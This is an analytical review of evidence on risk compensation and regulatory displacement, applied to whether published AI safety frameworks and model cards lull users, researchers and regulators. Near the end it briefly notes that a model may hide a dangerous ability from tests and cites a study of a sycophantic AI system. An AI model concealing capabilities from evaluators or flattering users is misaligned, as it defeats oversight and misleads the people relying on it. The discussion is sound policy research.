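Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), studied deaths instead. In 1996 he estimated that child-resistant packaging had cut the death rate from oral prescription drugs among children under five by up to 45%, preventing about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. In 2002 he estimated a 34% reduction for aspirin, or about 90 deaths prevented between 1973 and 1990. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* gives an earlier staff estimate of about 700 deaths prevented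 for aspirin and oral prescription drugs combined. Rodgers worked for the agency responsible for the rule, but these analyses addressed some obvious objections. The staff study, for instance, accounted for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in consumption of each medicine.

The two economists reached different conclusions partly because they counted different things. In 1989, according to the CPSC, 55 American children under five died from medicines or household chemicals, while poison centres were receiving nearly a million calls a year about actual or near-miss child poisonings. The child therefore survived in almost all the cases that poisoning figures count. If a cap slows a child down, the child may swallow two tablets instead of twenty. That still counts as a poisoning, but the cap may have prevented a death.

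They also made different comparisons. Viscusi compared aspirin poisonings with their earlier downward trend and looked for harm from medicines without child-resistant caps. Rodgers compared deaths from the capped medicines with the deaths expected without the packaging, given the wider fall in child deaths. His results are strong evidence that the caps prevented deaths from those medicines. But they provide little evidence about lulling with other medicines, because his figures would not include a child poisoned by an uncapped painkiller. Both men could be right, since the packaging could have saved several hundred lives while making some parents careless. Rodgers himself warned, in Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*, that child-resistant does not mean child-proof and that safe storage matters most.

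### How often compensation appears

Famous cases such as Peltzman's and Viscusi's are a poor guide to how common compensation is, because surprising results attract attention. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2018), Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues systematically searched for studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets, and found 23. Eighteen did not support the idea, three gave mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In ten of the 23, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

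The evidence cannot establish that compensation is as rare as it looks from the count. Most of the studies compared people who wore helmets with people who did not, and cautious cyclists may be more likely to wear helmets. A cautious rider could take slightly more risk because of a helmet and still ride more safely than someone without one. Only three studies observed the same people cycling both with and without a helmet.

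Two of these, both done in Norway, found that regular helmet users rode more slowly when they took the helmet off, while other cyclists did not change their speed. The Norwegian researchers saw this as support for compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues objected that slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that putting one on made anyone faster. The objection is fair, though the result is also what we would expect if regular users had gradually got used to riding faster with a helmet. The third study had cyclists who did not normally wear a helmet ride with and without one in random order. They did not slow down when they took it off, even after time to get used to it. The reviewers concluded that the evidence gave little or no support for compensation among cyclists, but did not rule it out elsewhere.

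Research on other devices is also mixed. On his website, Science Serving Society, the traffic researcher Leonard Evans proposes the neutral term "human behavior feedback" because responses to safety changes vary so widely. He also objects that the term "risk compensation" assumes an unproven explanation for the behaviour.

### When people compensate

People can adjust deliberately to a safety measure only if they notice it. Nothing reminds drivers that their car has a stronger steering column, but they do notice the road in front of them. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that Australian drivers went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. In Finland, researchers compared 548 km of road randomly chosen to get reflector posts with 586 km that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate did not fall.

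*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) complicates this. Participants wore either a helmet or a baseball cap, which they were told was only a mount for an eye tracker. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer task, even though a helmet could not protect them from anything in it. If the result is sound, a mere association with safety may be enough to change behaviour. But this was one of the two studies in the helmet review that supported risk compensation, and a computer task is very different from cycling in traffic.

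Overestimating the protection makes compensation more harmful. Someone who thinks a cap is childproof, when it only slows a child down, sees no reason to put the bottle on a high shelf. Experience usually corrects such mistakes in time, as it did when Swedes and Icelanders overestimated the danger of driving after their countries changed sides of the road. Parents are less likely to learn this way because most never see a poisoning.

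How much people compensate also depends on how burdensome it is to take care. Parents left safety caps off because the caps were a nuisance, and racing drivers lose races if they slow down. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites an experiment in which people who did not normally wear seat belts drove faster and closer to the car in front when researchers made them buckle up. Cyclists who already ride at a comfortable speed may gain little from going faster, which could be one reason the helmet studies find so little risk compensation.

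### From a device to a document

A seat belt still protects a driver who becomes less careful, but a published policy protects nobody unless it changes what the company does. Relaxing is therefore more dangerous with policies than with devices. In the earlier model, raising the share of flaws the company catches from 50% to 55% would lower the risk from 3.0% to 2.7% if outsiders stayed equally watchful. If they relaxed enough to use up half of that benefit, the risk would be 2.85%. If the company had not improved, the same relaxation would raise the risk to about 3.2%. The finding that drivers rarely cancel the whole benefit of a seat belt is thus reassuring only about policies that change a company's conduct.

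Reckless drivers also endanger themselves, which gives them a reason to limit the risks they take. An official who cancels an inspection, or a manager who approves an AI agent for use across a firm, may suffer little of the resulting harm. This again supports the argument that policies can raise risk, though there is little direct evidence that people take less care when somebody else bears the risk. The parents in Viscusi's study are one example, since their children swallowed the pills. In another study in the helmet review, motorists left a cyclist less room on average when he wore a helmet. The cyclist was the researcher, and a later analysis found that the helmet had no effect on whether drivers left at least a metre.

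Outsiders differ in what they gain by relaxing. A user who stops checking an AI agent's actions saves time every day, much as a parent does by leaving the cap off a medicine bottle, so the analogy works fairly well for users. A regulator gains time to inspect other companies. But researchers and journalists build their reputations partly by finding faults, so the studies of drivers and parents give no reason to expect them to relax.

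A document is also less noticeable than a seat belt or a bottle cap. Most people who use an AI model will never open its model card, which is evidence against a large direct effect on users. They may still hear that the company has a safety policy. Those who do read the card can learn what the tests missed, whereas a bottle cap comes with no information about how it can fail. Readers who understand the tests' limits may relax only as far as the evidence justifies, or become more careful. Experiments on how people read written assurances are better evidence of these effects than any study of cars.

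Experience does less to correct misjudgments about severe AI risks than about traffic accidents. Drivers have near misses, and states publish road deaths every year. A framework for preventing catastrophic misuse could be inadequate for years before an incident revealed it, and the absence of incidents might look like evidence that it worked. People would have little of the feedback that Wilde's self-correcting process depends on. Reports of smaller incidents can help, but only if those incidents have the same causes as the severe ones.

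The spread of carelessness to medicines without safety caps suggests that one company's careful framework could also reduce scrutiny of developers with no framework, if officials who read it come to trust AI developers in general. Studies of cars and medicines can't establish whether this happens. Comparing the scrutiny of companies that publish policies with that of companies that don't would miss a loss of vigilance that affected both groups equally. Researchers would also need to compare the scrutiny of each group before and after the policies appeared.

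## Whether voluntary programmes make regulators and voters ease off

Governments and voters have dealt with companies' voluntary promises for decades, especially on pollution, so researchers can study their reactions directly instead of inferring them from how drivers and parents behave. In a voluntary programme, companies agree to do more than the law requires. This could reduce demand for new laws or make the laws that pass weaker. Political scientists often call this preemption; a plainer name is regulatory displacement. A programme could also lead inspectors to check its members less often under existing laws. These effects need separate evidence, because a company may avoid a new tax and still be inspected as often as before.

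### Experiments on support for new laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation among three groups that often call for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The researchers first asked participants how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme that companies might adopt and asked about the strict measures again.

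The programmes described in Malhotra (2019) varied in depth and breadth. Companies made their plastic containers with 70% recycled content in a deep programme and 30% in a shallow one. Either all the companies in the industry took part or only half did.

Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher rules. The researchers also simulated which side would prevail. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases without any programme, 16% when every company joined a shallow programme, and 4% when every company joined a deep one. Programmes that only half the companies joined made little difference. With full participation, the shallow programme had about four fifths of the effect of the deep one, though it required less than half as much recycled content.

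These percentages don't measure the share of people who changed their minds, because a small shift among many people can change which side usually wins when opinion is closely divided.

In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation only when nearly all companies joined. In the published article, they make the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all companies joined. Malhotra suggests that people may see a programme as a true substitute for regulation only if it covers the whole industry.

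The experiments are good evidence that a voluntary programme can change what people say they want. They are weaker evidence about politics, because people answered soon after reading a short description. In a real campaign, somebody would tell them that 30% recycled content isn't much. An official whose support for a ban drops in a survey might still vote for it.

Corporate action can have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) covers two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. It compares the idea that announcements make people think companies are dealing with a problem with the idea that they draw attention to a problem that needs a law. Announcements could increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on a person's politics. These results may be consistent with the packaging experiments if news of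 a few companies changing their practices shows that change is possible, while news that all of them have changed suggests that nothing more is needed.

### Why companies volunteer

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic explanation for why companies would pay for such programmes. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than it costs them. Companies that clean up somewhat in advance reduce what consumers would gain from a law, and can reduce it enough that lobbying is no longer worthwhile.

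Suppose, for example, that a strict law would be worth 100 to consumers and winning the law would cost them 30. They would gain 70 overall, so companies must offer improvements worth at least 70 to keep them out of politics. If winning the law cost 80 instead, improvements worth 20 would be enough. In both cases consumers do at least as well as they would by fighting for the law, and companies can choose cheaper methods than it might have prescribed. In their 1998 working paper, Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

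They also examined releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. A greater threat led companies to release less. This supports the idea that companies clean up to avoid new laws, though it doesn't show that any particular law failed to pass as a result.

The favourable result for consumers depends on their knowing how much the companies' improvements are worth. If the improvements are worth 40 and consumers think they are worth 70, consumers will give up a fight that would have left them 30 better off. The packaging experiments suggest that this mistake is easy to make, since people responded more to the number of companies taking part than to what the companies did.

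Thomas Lyon, who co-developed the model, is more optimistic in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003). Lyon argues that activists who are disappointed by a programme can still press for a law, using the money and energy they saved earlier. This is a safeguard against a problem that people can see getting worse, but it is less useful against a rare disaster.

Lyon contrasts two cases from the chemical industry. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical manufacturers created a programme called Responsible Care, and their trade association required every member to join. One aim of the programme was to forestall government intervention, and a former president of the association called the programme the industry's "franchise to operate".

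DuPont, by contrast, acted alone. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, by 1999. At the time, an international treaty required only a 50% cut by that date. Two years later, governments tightened the treaty to end production by 2000, and many people credited DuPont's decision with encouraging the change. DuPont had shown that substitutes were feasible, and since it led the market in them, it profited from a rule that forced its competitors to switch.

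Sometimes a voluntary programme appears because a law has failed. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993, abandoned it by June after fierce opposition, and later that year presented a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes, which therefore can't have caused the tax to fail. In such cases, Inaraja Vera argues in *Voluntary Regulation*, a voluntary programme is better than no regulation. But Lyon points out that the expectation of a programme can do harm before the programme exists. An industry has more reason to spend money on defeating a bill if it expects help and a voluntary scheme afterwards.

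### The German climate declaration of 1995

In the early 1990s the German government was considering a tax on carbon and energy and an ordinance on the use of waste heat, both of which industry opposed. The European Environment Agency's case study *Germany* describes talks about a voluntary alternative that began around 1990 and then slowed. In December 1994, with an international climate conference in Berlin approaching, the government threatened to introduce both measures. Industry published its voluntary declaration in March 1995.

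Fifteen associations promised to reduce carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20% between 1987 and 2005, and in return the government held back the tax and the ordinance. Strictly speaking, a 1% reduction would have satisfied the promise, because it said "up to" 20%. The declaration had no sanctions, no monitoring and no targets for individual companies.

The promise also required little in practice. Kübler (1998) reports in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection* that industry had already met most of its commitments for 2005 by 1994 and 1995. Some of this progress came from closing and modernising East German plants after reunification.

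Böhringer and Frondel, in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, compared the promise with what companies would probably have done anyway. They could do this only for cement, the one industry with enough data from before the declaration. From 1974 to 1995, cement makers had reduced the fuel they used per kilogram of cement by about 0.63% a year. Continuing that trend to 2005 would have brought the industry almost exactly to its target. Their simple method left out energy prices. Fuel became cheaper in the late 1990s, so keeping to the trend may have taken some effort.

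The case fits the idea of displacement well. The associations covered most of industry, asked for relief from specific measures, and got it in exchange for a weak promise. They were open about their motive. The *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI* (1995), issued in November 1995 by the German industry federation BDI and its Japanese counterpart Keidanren, argued against an energy tax and for voluntary agreements. It is uncertain whether Germany would otherwise have introduced the tax. The European Environment Agency thought the tax had become very unlikely anyway, because a special tax to pay for reunification had turned people against new taxes.

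Not everyone relaxed. Environmental groups, which the negotiators had excluded, attacked the declaration once they could read it, as did several research institutes. Within a year industry had replaced it with a stronger version, which had a definite target of a 20% reduction from 1990 levels, annual public reports and an independent institute to verify them. Twelve associations added targets for their total emissions. In 2000, partly under government pressure, industry raised the overall target to 28%. Publication had helped critics improve the promise, but the government still held back measures that the European Environment Agency expected to be more effective.

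*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of boycotts, self-regulation and law, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The harm from a delay depends on how quickly the danger grows. A two-year wait for a packaging rule means two more years of plastic waste, whereas AI developers may release several generations of more capable models in that time.

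### Fewer inspections under the 33/50 programme

Inspectors can treat each company differently, and they may have good reasons to inspect members of a voluntary programme less often. An agency can use the time it saves to inspect plants that pollute more, and the prospect of fewer inspections gives companies a reason to join and cut their pollution. Inspecting members less often is a mistake if they haven't improved, or if they stay careful only because inspectors keep coming.

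The American 33/50 programme can be used to test both possibilities. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The targets were not legally enforceable. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined, including many of the largest polluters. The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from normal enforcement and other companies would get no extra scrutiny.

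Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, checked whether that was true. They studied manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995, using pollution data and records of Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions, which ranged from notices of violation to lawsuits and criminal charges.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a company's releases, 1991 to 1995 | −50% | −34% |
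| Facilities inspected in an average year, 1989–91 | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| Facilities inspected in an average year, 1992–95 | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Facilities facing enforcement action in an average year, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Facilities facing enforcement action in an average year, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

Enforcement against members increased, but by less than it did against other companies. Someone who looked only at members would have concluded that regulators had not relaxed.

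Simple comparisons can also mislead because members averaged about 34,000 employees, against 5,000 for non-members, and because companies that chose to join might have cleaned up anyway. Innes and Sam therefore used statistical models to account for size, industry, location and the decision to join. They estimated that joining reduced members' pollution by a total of more than 45% of its 1990 level. They also estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced the number of inspections at a member's facility by 37%, the chance of any inspection during the year by 26%, and the chance of enforcement action by 44%. The reductions in enforcement in 1993 and 1994 were smaller and could have been due to chance.

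Regulators inspect cleaner plants less often, whether or not they belong to a programme. Innes and Sam estimated that this effect reduced inspections by only about another 6% by 1995. Most of the reduction for members therefore came from joining, despite the EPA's assurance that joining would make no difference.

On these estimates, the relief looks like an efficient reward. Between 70 and 85% of the reduction in pollution came in 1992, and inspections did not clearly fall until 1993. Companies that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, as we would expect if the hope of lighter treatment attracted them.

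But economists disagree about how much the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam cite an earlier estimate by Khanna and Damon of less than 19%, and an argument by Vidovic and Khanna that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. Innes and Sam also accounted for changes over time, with a broader range of manufacturers, and still found a large effect.

The earlier model of AI risk illustrates how much depends on this. It started from a risk of 3.0%, with outsiders catching 40% of the flaws that the company missed. Suppose they now catch 37% fewer, in line with the fall in inspections, or about 25% of those flaws. If the company also lets 45% fewer flaws escape, the risk falls to 2.1%. If it lets 19% fewer escape, the risk stays at about 3.0%, and if it doesn't improve at all, the risk rises to 3.7%. Pollution and flaws in AI models are different, but the same amount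 of easing off can be efficient, harmless or dangerous, depending on an improvement that experts have struggled to measure.

The relief may also have been too broad. The programme covered 17 chemicals, but inspectors enforcing the Clean Air Act also look for others. A company could have met its 33/50 target and still needed monitoring for other pollutants.

### Companies that report their own violations

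A company that reports its own violation gives regulators better evidence than one that signs a pledge, because it admits a fault they might not have found. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can reduce or waive some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves.

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies which reported themselves and made this commitment went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. They also found that regulators had used the reports as a rule of thumb for identifying companies that policed themselves well, and had moved enforcement resources away from those companies. They concluded that the companies' improvement justified this shift.

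An earlier version of the research, from 2008, suggests that regulators eased off mainly where it was safe to do so, rather than simply trusting companies' commitments. On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. When Toffel and Short divided the facilities by past record, they found strong evidence of both effects among those with clean records, but none among those with a history of problems. This is the clearest support for the efficient reading. It is clearer than the 33/50 results because the reduced scrutiny and the improvement appeared in the same group of facilities.

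Stopping inspections of those facilities would still be risky. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short found that companies that promise to police themselves do comply better, but only under certain conditions, and that monitoring them works better than warning them. If monitoring helps make such promises effective, a regulator who rewards them by ending all inspections may undo the improvement. Inspecting less often may still be a sensible reward.

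Publishing a safety framework is more like joining the 33/50 programme than reporting a violation. An AI company disclosing that it had broken its own framework would be closer to a self-report. The EPA also had a database of toxic releases going back to before the programme began, and regulators who wanted to reward AI companies would have nothing comparable.

### When an industry has few leading companies

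A few AI developers can reach full participation much more easily than thousands of manufacturers can. The best-known American developers already have safety frameworks. A voter who learns that all the leading AI companies have safety policies is in much the same position as the people in the packaging experiments who read that every company had joined.

If people react to AI policies as they did to packaging, those policies could be quite weak and still reduce support for a law. An industry that wanted to avoid regulation would gain more by persuading the last few companies to adopt a modest standard than by strengthening the standard for the rest. Some existing frameworks don't include conditions for halting development. Malhotra thinks people's tendency to look at how many companies take part makes it more important for independent bodies to audit companies and tell the public what they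 find.

In an industry with three leading developers, one refusal to join a voluntary programme lowers participation from 100% to 67%. The packaging experiments compared 50% participation with 100%, so they don't establish how people would react to a figure in between. One holdout among three famous companies might also attract more attention than hundreds of holdouts among thousands of companies.

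AI companies also have reasons to split from each other over regulation. A City Journal article describes the industry as "wired for competition, not collaboration" and calls this the biggest obstacle to effective self-regulation. A developer that already has good safeguards might support a law that makes its rivals pay for them, much as DuPont benefited from tighter rules on chlorofluorocarbons. One company's strong policy could then increase the demand for regulation.

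Counting companies is a poor way to judge a severe risk. If companies that make 95% of an industry's packaging improve it, the remaining 5% can do only limited damage, but a single AI developer outside a programme, or inside it with a weak policy, could cause a disaster. Böhringer and Frondel noticed a related problem with industry-wide promises: companies that already have high standards may join and save the others from regulation. If legislators dropped an AI bill because nearly every developer had a policy, the developers that most needed regulating would benefit most.

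Inspectors eased off on members of 33/50 even though only about one in eight of the invited companies joined, so lighter inspection doesn't require nearly everyone to take part. An agency that inspects AI developers could likewise ease off on a single company with an impressive policy. Where no such agency exists, there are no inspections to reduce, and the greater danger is that legislators will see less need to create one.

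## Whether users and researchers relax when they read assurances

After reading a company's assurances, users might take fewer precautions with its AI models, and researchers might look less hard for faults. No known experiment has measured how careful people are after reading a leading developer's safety framework or model card. The closest evidence comes from studies of privacy policies, trust seals on websites, disclosed conflicts of interest and labels on AI systems.

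### What people think a privacy policy promises

A website's privacy policy describes how its owner uses visitors' data, which may include selling them. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) covers six national surveys in which interviewers asked American internet users whether a privacy policy meant that a company would keep their information to itself. The wording varied, and in some years the question was only about sharing without permission. In every survey, most people who gave a definite answer wrongly believed that a policy gave them this protection.

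| Year | People who gave a definite answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,155 | 59% |
| 2005 | 1,257 | 71% |
| 2009 | 842 | 73% |
| 2012 | 1,228 | 65% |
| 2014 | 1,034 | 54% |
| 2015 | 1,399 | 63% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure. Of everyone interviewed, about 62% were wrong in 2009, 53% in 2012 and 58% in 2015, the three years with nearly identical questions. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports 56% from a later survey.

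Turow told the Pew Research Center that many people don't read privacy policies. By one estimate, reading every policy a typical user came across would take 25 days a year. People seem to be reassured by the words "privacy policy" themselves. The words "model card" or "safety framework" could reassure people in a similar way, though they are probably much less familiar to the public.

People who misread the label were also more content with the protection they had. In 2009, 62% of them agreed that existing laws and company practices protected privacy reasonably well, compared with 44% of people who understood the label. In 2012 the figures were 62% and 40%. If misreading the label made people more content, privacy policies may have weakened demand for stronger laws. But trusting people may give the optimistic answer to both questions. Turow and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone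 shared more data because a site had a policy.

### Trust seals on untrustworthy websites

Some websites display a seal from an outside body that certifies their conduct. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with automated software. The software signed up at each site with a new email address to count the resulting junk mail, and installed the site's programs on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

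Edelman compared about half a million of the most visited sites. Of the 924 with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained when he accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. Only three of the 287 sites with BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though the number is too small to rule out chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, which was slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

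TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. TRUSTe also had a fair defence in the choice of tests, because its rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer. A site could therefore keep all its promises to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But this is little comfort to a user who took the seal as a general sign of safety. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

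By the updating rule used earlier, a TRUSTe seal should have made visitors more suspicious, since sites with the seal were roughly twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman studied the sites, not their visitors, so he didn't establish that anyone had become less careful. But he cites research showing that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers, which suggests that buyers found the seals reassuring.

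TRUSTe also collected fees from the sites it certified, and by its own count it revoked only two certificates in ten years. AI companies that choose and pay their auditors could give them the same incentive to be lenient. Edelman's results suggest that an outside check is worth relying on only if the checker is willing to rule against the companies that pay it.

### Warnings about biased advice

A model card also contains warnings, such as that the tests could have missed something. Experiments on conflicts of interest are useful because they measure how people react when they learn that an adviser may be biased.

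In the best-known of these, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Of the 147 students, some acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely, and the others as estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a note in large type beneath the advice disclosed that conflict of interest. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

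| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. They may have felt that the estimators had been fairly warned, or wanted to make up for the scepticism they expected. Estimators moved further from the advice after the warning, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and that shift could have been due to chance. Their average guess was almost exactly right because students tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. Individual guesses were scattered, however, and the typical error grew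 by 30%.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment, on house prices with 261 people, that addressed the undervaluing problem. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. Sunita Sah repeated the work in 2019 and confirmed the effect on advisers, but found little or no effect on the people they advised.

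*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased when they thought it was to look after themselves. An AI company that has published the limits of its tests might therefore feel freer to release a doubtful model, or more bound to be careful, depending on its staff's attitudes.

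The experiments mostly show that readers fail to become more careful, which is different from relaxing. A warning that readers ignore leaves their vigilance unchanged, but a warning could lower it if they took the company's frankness as a sign of competence. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) studied this possibility in online blogs, with one field study and five experiments. As the title indicates, a disclosure can act as a sign of expertise, and its effect depends on whether people process it automatically or think it over.

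### Experiments on AI labels and certificates

Researchers have begun to test the effects of assurances about AI directly, with mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that one study found AI trust labels raised trust, while another found no evidence that they did. The results may differ because labels matter most for systems people consider moderately trustworthy.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Some read about an AI adviser with no quality assurance. Others read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the AI adviser, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it would work correctly. A comparison group had a human adviser.

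| | No assurance | Certified AI | Mathematically verified AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three groups. This is evidence against certificates lulling people to a large degree, though the money was imaginary and the study could have missed a modest effect. The certificate also came with a plain statement that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, which may have kept people cautious. But people felt they understood the verified adviser better, though they had learned little about how it worked. That feeling might matter more with a long model card, which gives readers many more details.

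The experiment that comes closest to testing a model card is *“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), in which participants judged a biased model after reading an explanation of it. Some explanations included extra material, such as statistics on the model's accuracy, that looked informative but distracted from the bias or gave an incomplete account of the model. As the title indicates, the additions led people to support a model that didn't deserve it. A company could unintentionally cause the same mistake by publishing many good test results next to one bad one.

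Warnings can have the opposite effect and lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of chatbots. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health risks lowered it further. The cards had the largest effect on people who knew least about AI, who had also been the most trusting. But participants had to wait five seconds at each card and rate how important it was, and few people give a model card that much attention. Many model cards also leave out risks. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, only 17.4% of model cards had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations, according to a study Zhou and colleagues cite.

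Lower trust may not make people behave more carefully. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that flattered its users. Among 2,610 participants, those who read that the system was sycophantic rated its moral trustworthiness 0.18 standard deviations lower and said they were less likely to return to it. But the labels had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. Surveys that measure only trust could therefore overstate how much a warning protects people.

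There is even less evidence on support for regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, people who trusted technology firms were about as likely to favour AI regulation as people who didn't. This counts against the idea that trust in companies weakens support for regulation, although the survey didn't test whether learning about a particular company's safety policy changes that support. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, so a safety policy might still reduce support if it made the risk seem smaller.

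### The argument that frameworks imply too much confidence

Researchers are more likely than users to read a framework closely. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions up to March 2025. MIRI has long warned about catastrophe from advanced AI, but the three wrote for themselves, not for MIRI as a whole.

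They objected mainly that the companies listed foreseeable dangers and guarded only against those. None of the five estimated the total risk, including dangers nobody had thought of, or said how much risk it would accept after all its safeguards were in place. The writers thought this amounted to assuming that whatever the framework left out was safe enough to ignore.

Some omissions were deliberate. Anthropic wrote that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, yet it also promised a compelling case that it had evaluated every substantial threat. Meta counted a catastrophic scenario only if it could identify and simulate the chain of causes. Collman and colleagues point out that failing to find such a chain doesn't prove that none exists.

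Similarly, they argued that a model may have a dangerous ability even if it shows none in a test, because the testers may not have found how to bring it out or the model may have hidden it. They thought the frameworks did not adequately allow for this. They quoted sentences from several companies and inserted missing words such as "we believe" or "we assess". For example, Anthropic had described its existing safeguards as appropriate for its models, when it could only say it believed they were.

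This shows that the wording was stronger than the evidence could support, but not that it misled readers. It plainly didn't mislead the writers. Companies have since moved some way towards what the writers wanted. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its tests have limits, and Anthropic has published Risk Reports.

Collman and colleagues wanted companies to publish the estimated total risk, the reliability of each safeguard, and the risk the company would accept. They argued that even a rough guess about unforeseen dangers would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 0.2% chance. Experts could then challenge the estimate. But most readers can't tell a careful 0.2% from an invented one, and the experiment on misleading detail suggests that a precise figure may reassure them more than an admission that nobody knows the risk.

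### How a company's tests can narrow the search

When a company publishes a list of dangers and its test results, outsiders have a ready set of questions, such as whether the cyberattack tests were hard enough or whether the scores justified the release. Asking what the company never tested takes more work, and they may have no data to start from. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, so a reviewer who followed its framework category by category would not examine persuasion.

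A test's name can also suggest that it measures more than it does. xAI's draft framework described a test called MASK as a way "to evaluate honesty". MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Collman and colleagues objected that a good score shows only that testers found little dishonesty under those conditions. A reader who sees "honesty" in a table of results may decide not to investigate it.

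Numbers chosen by a company may be hard to set aside. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, even when the researchers warned them that the source was trying to push them that way. Similarly, Anthropic chose a doubling of the pace of AI progress as its threshold, and outsiders who debate whether AI has caused that doubling may spend less time asking whether a smaller speed-up would already be dangerous.

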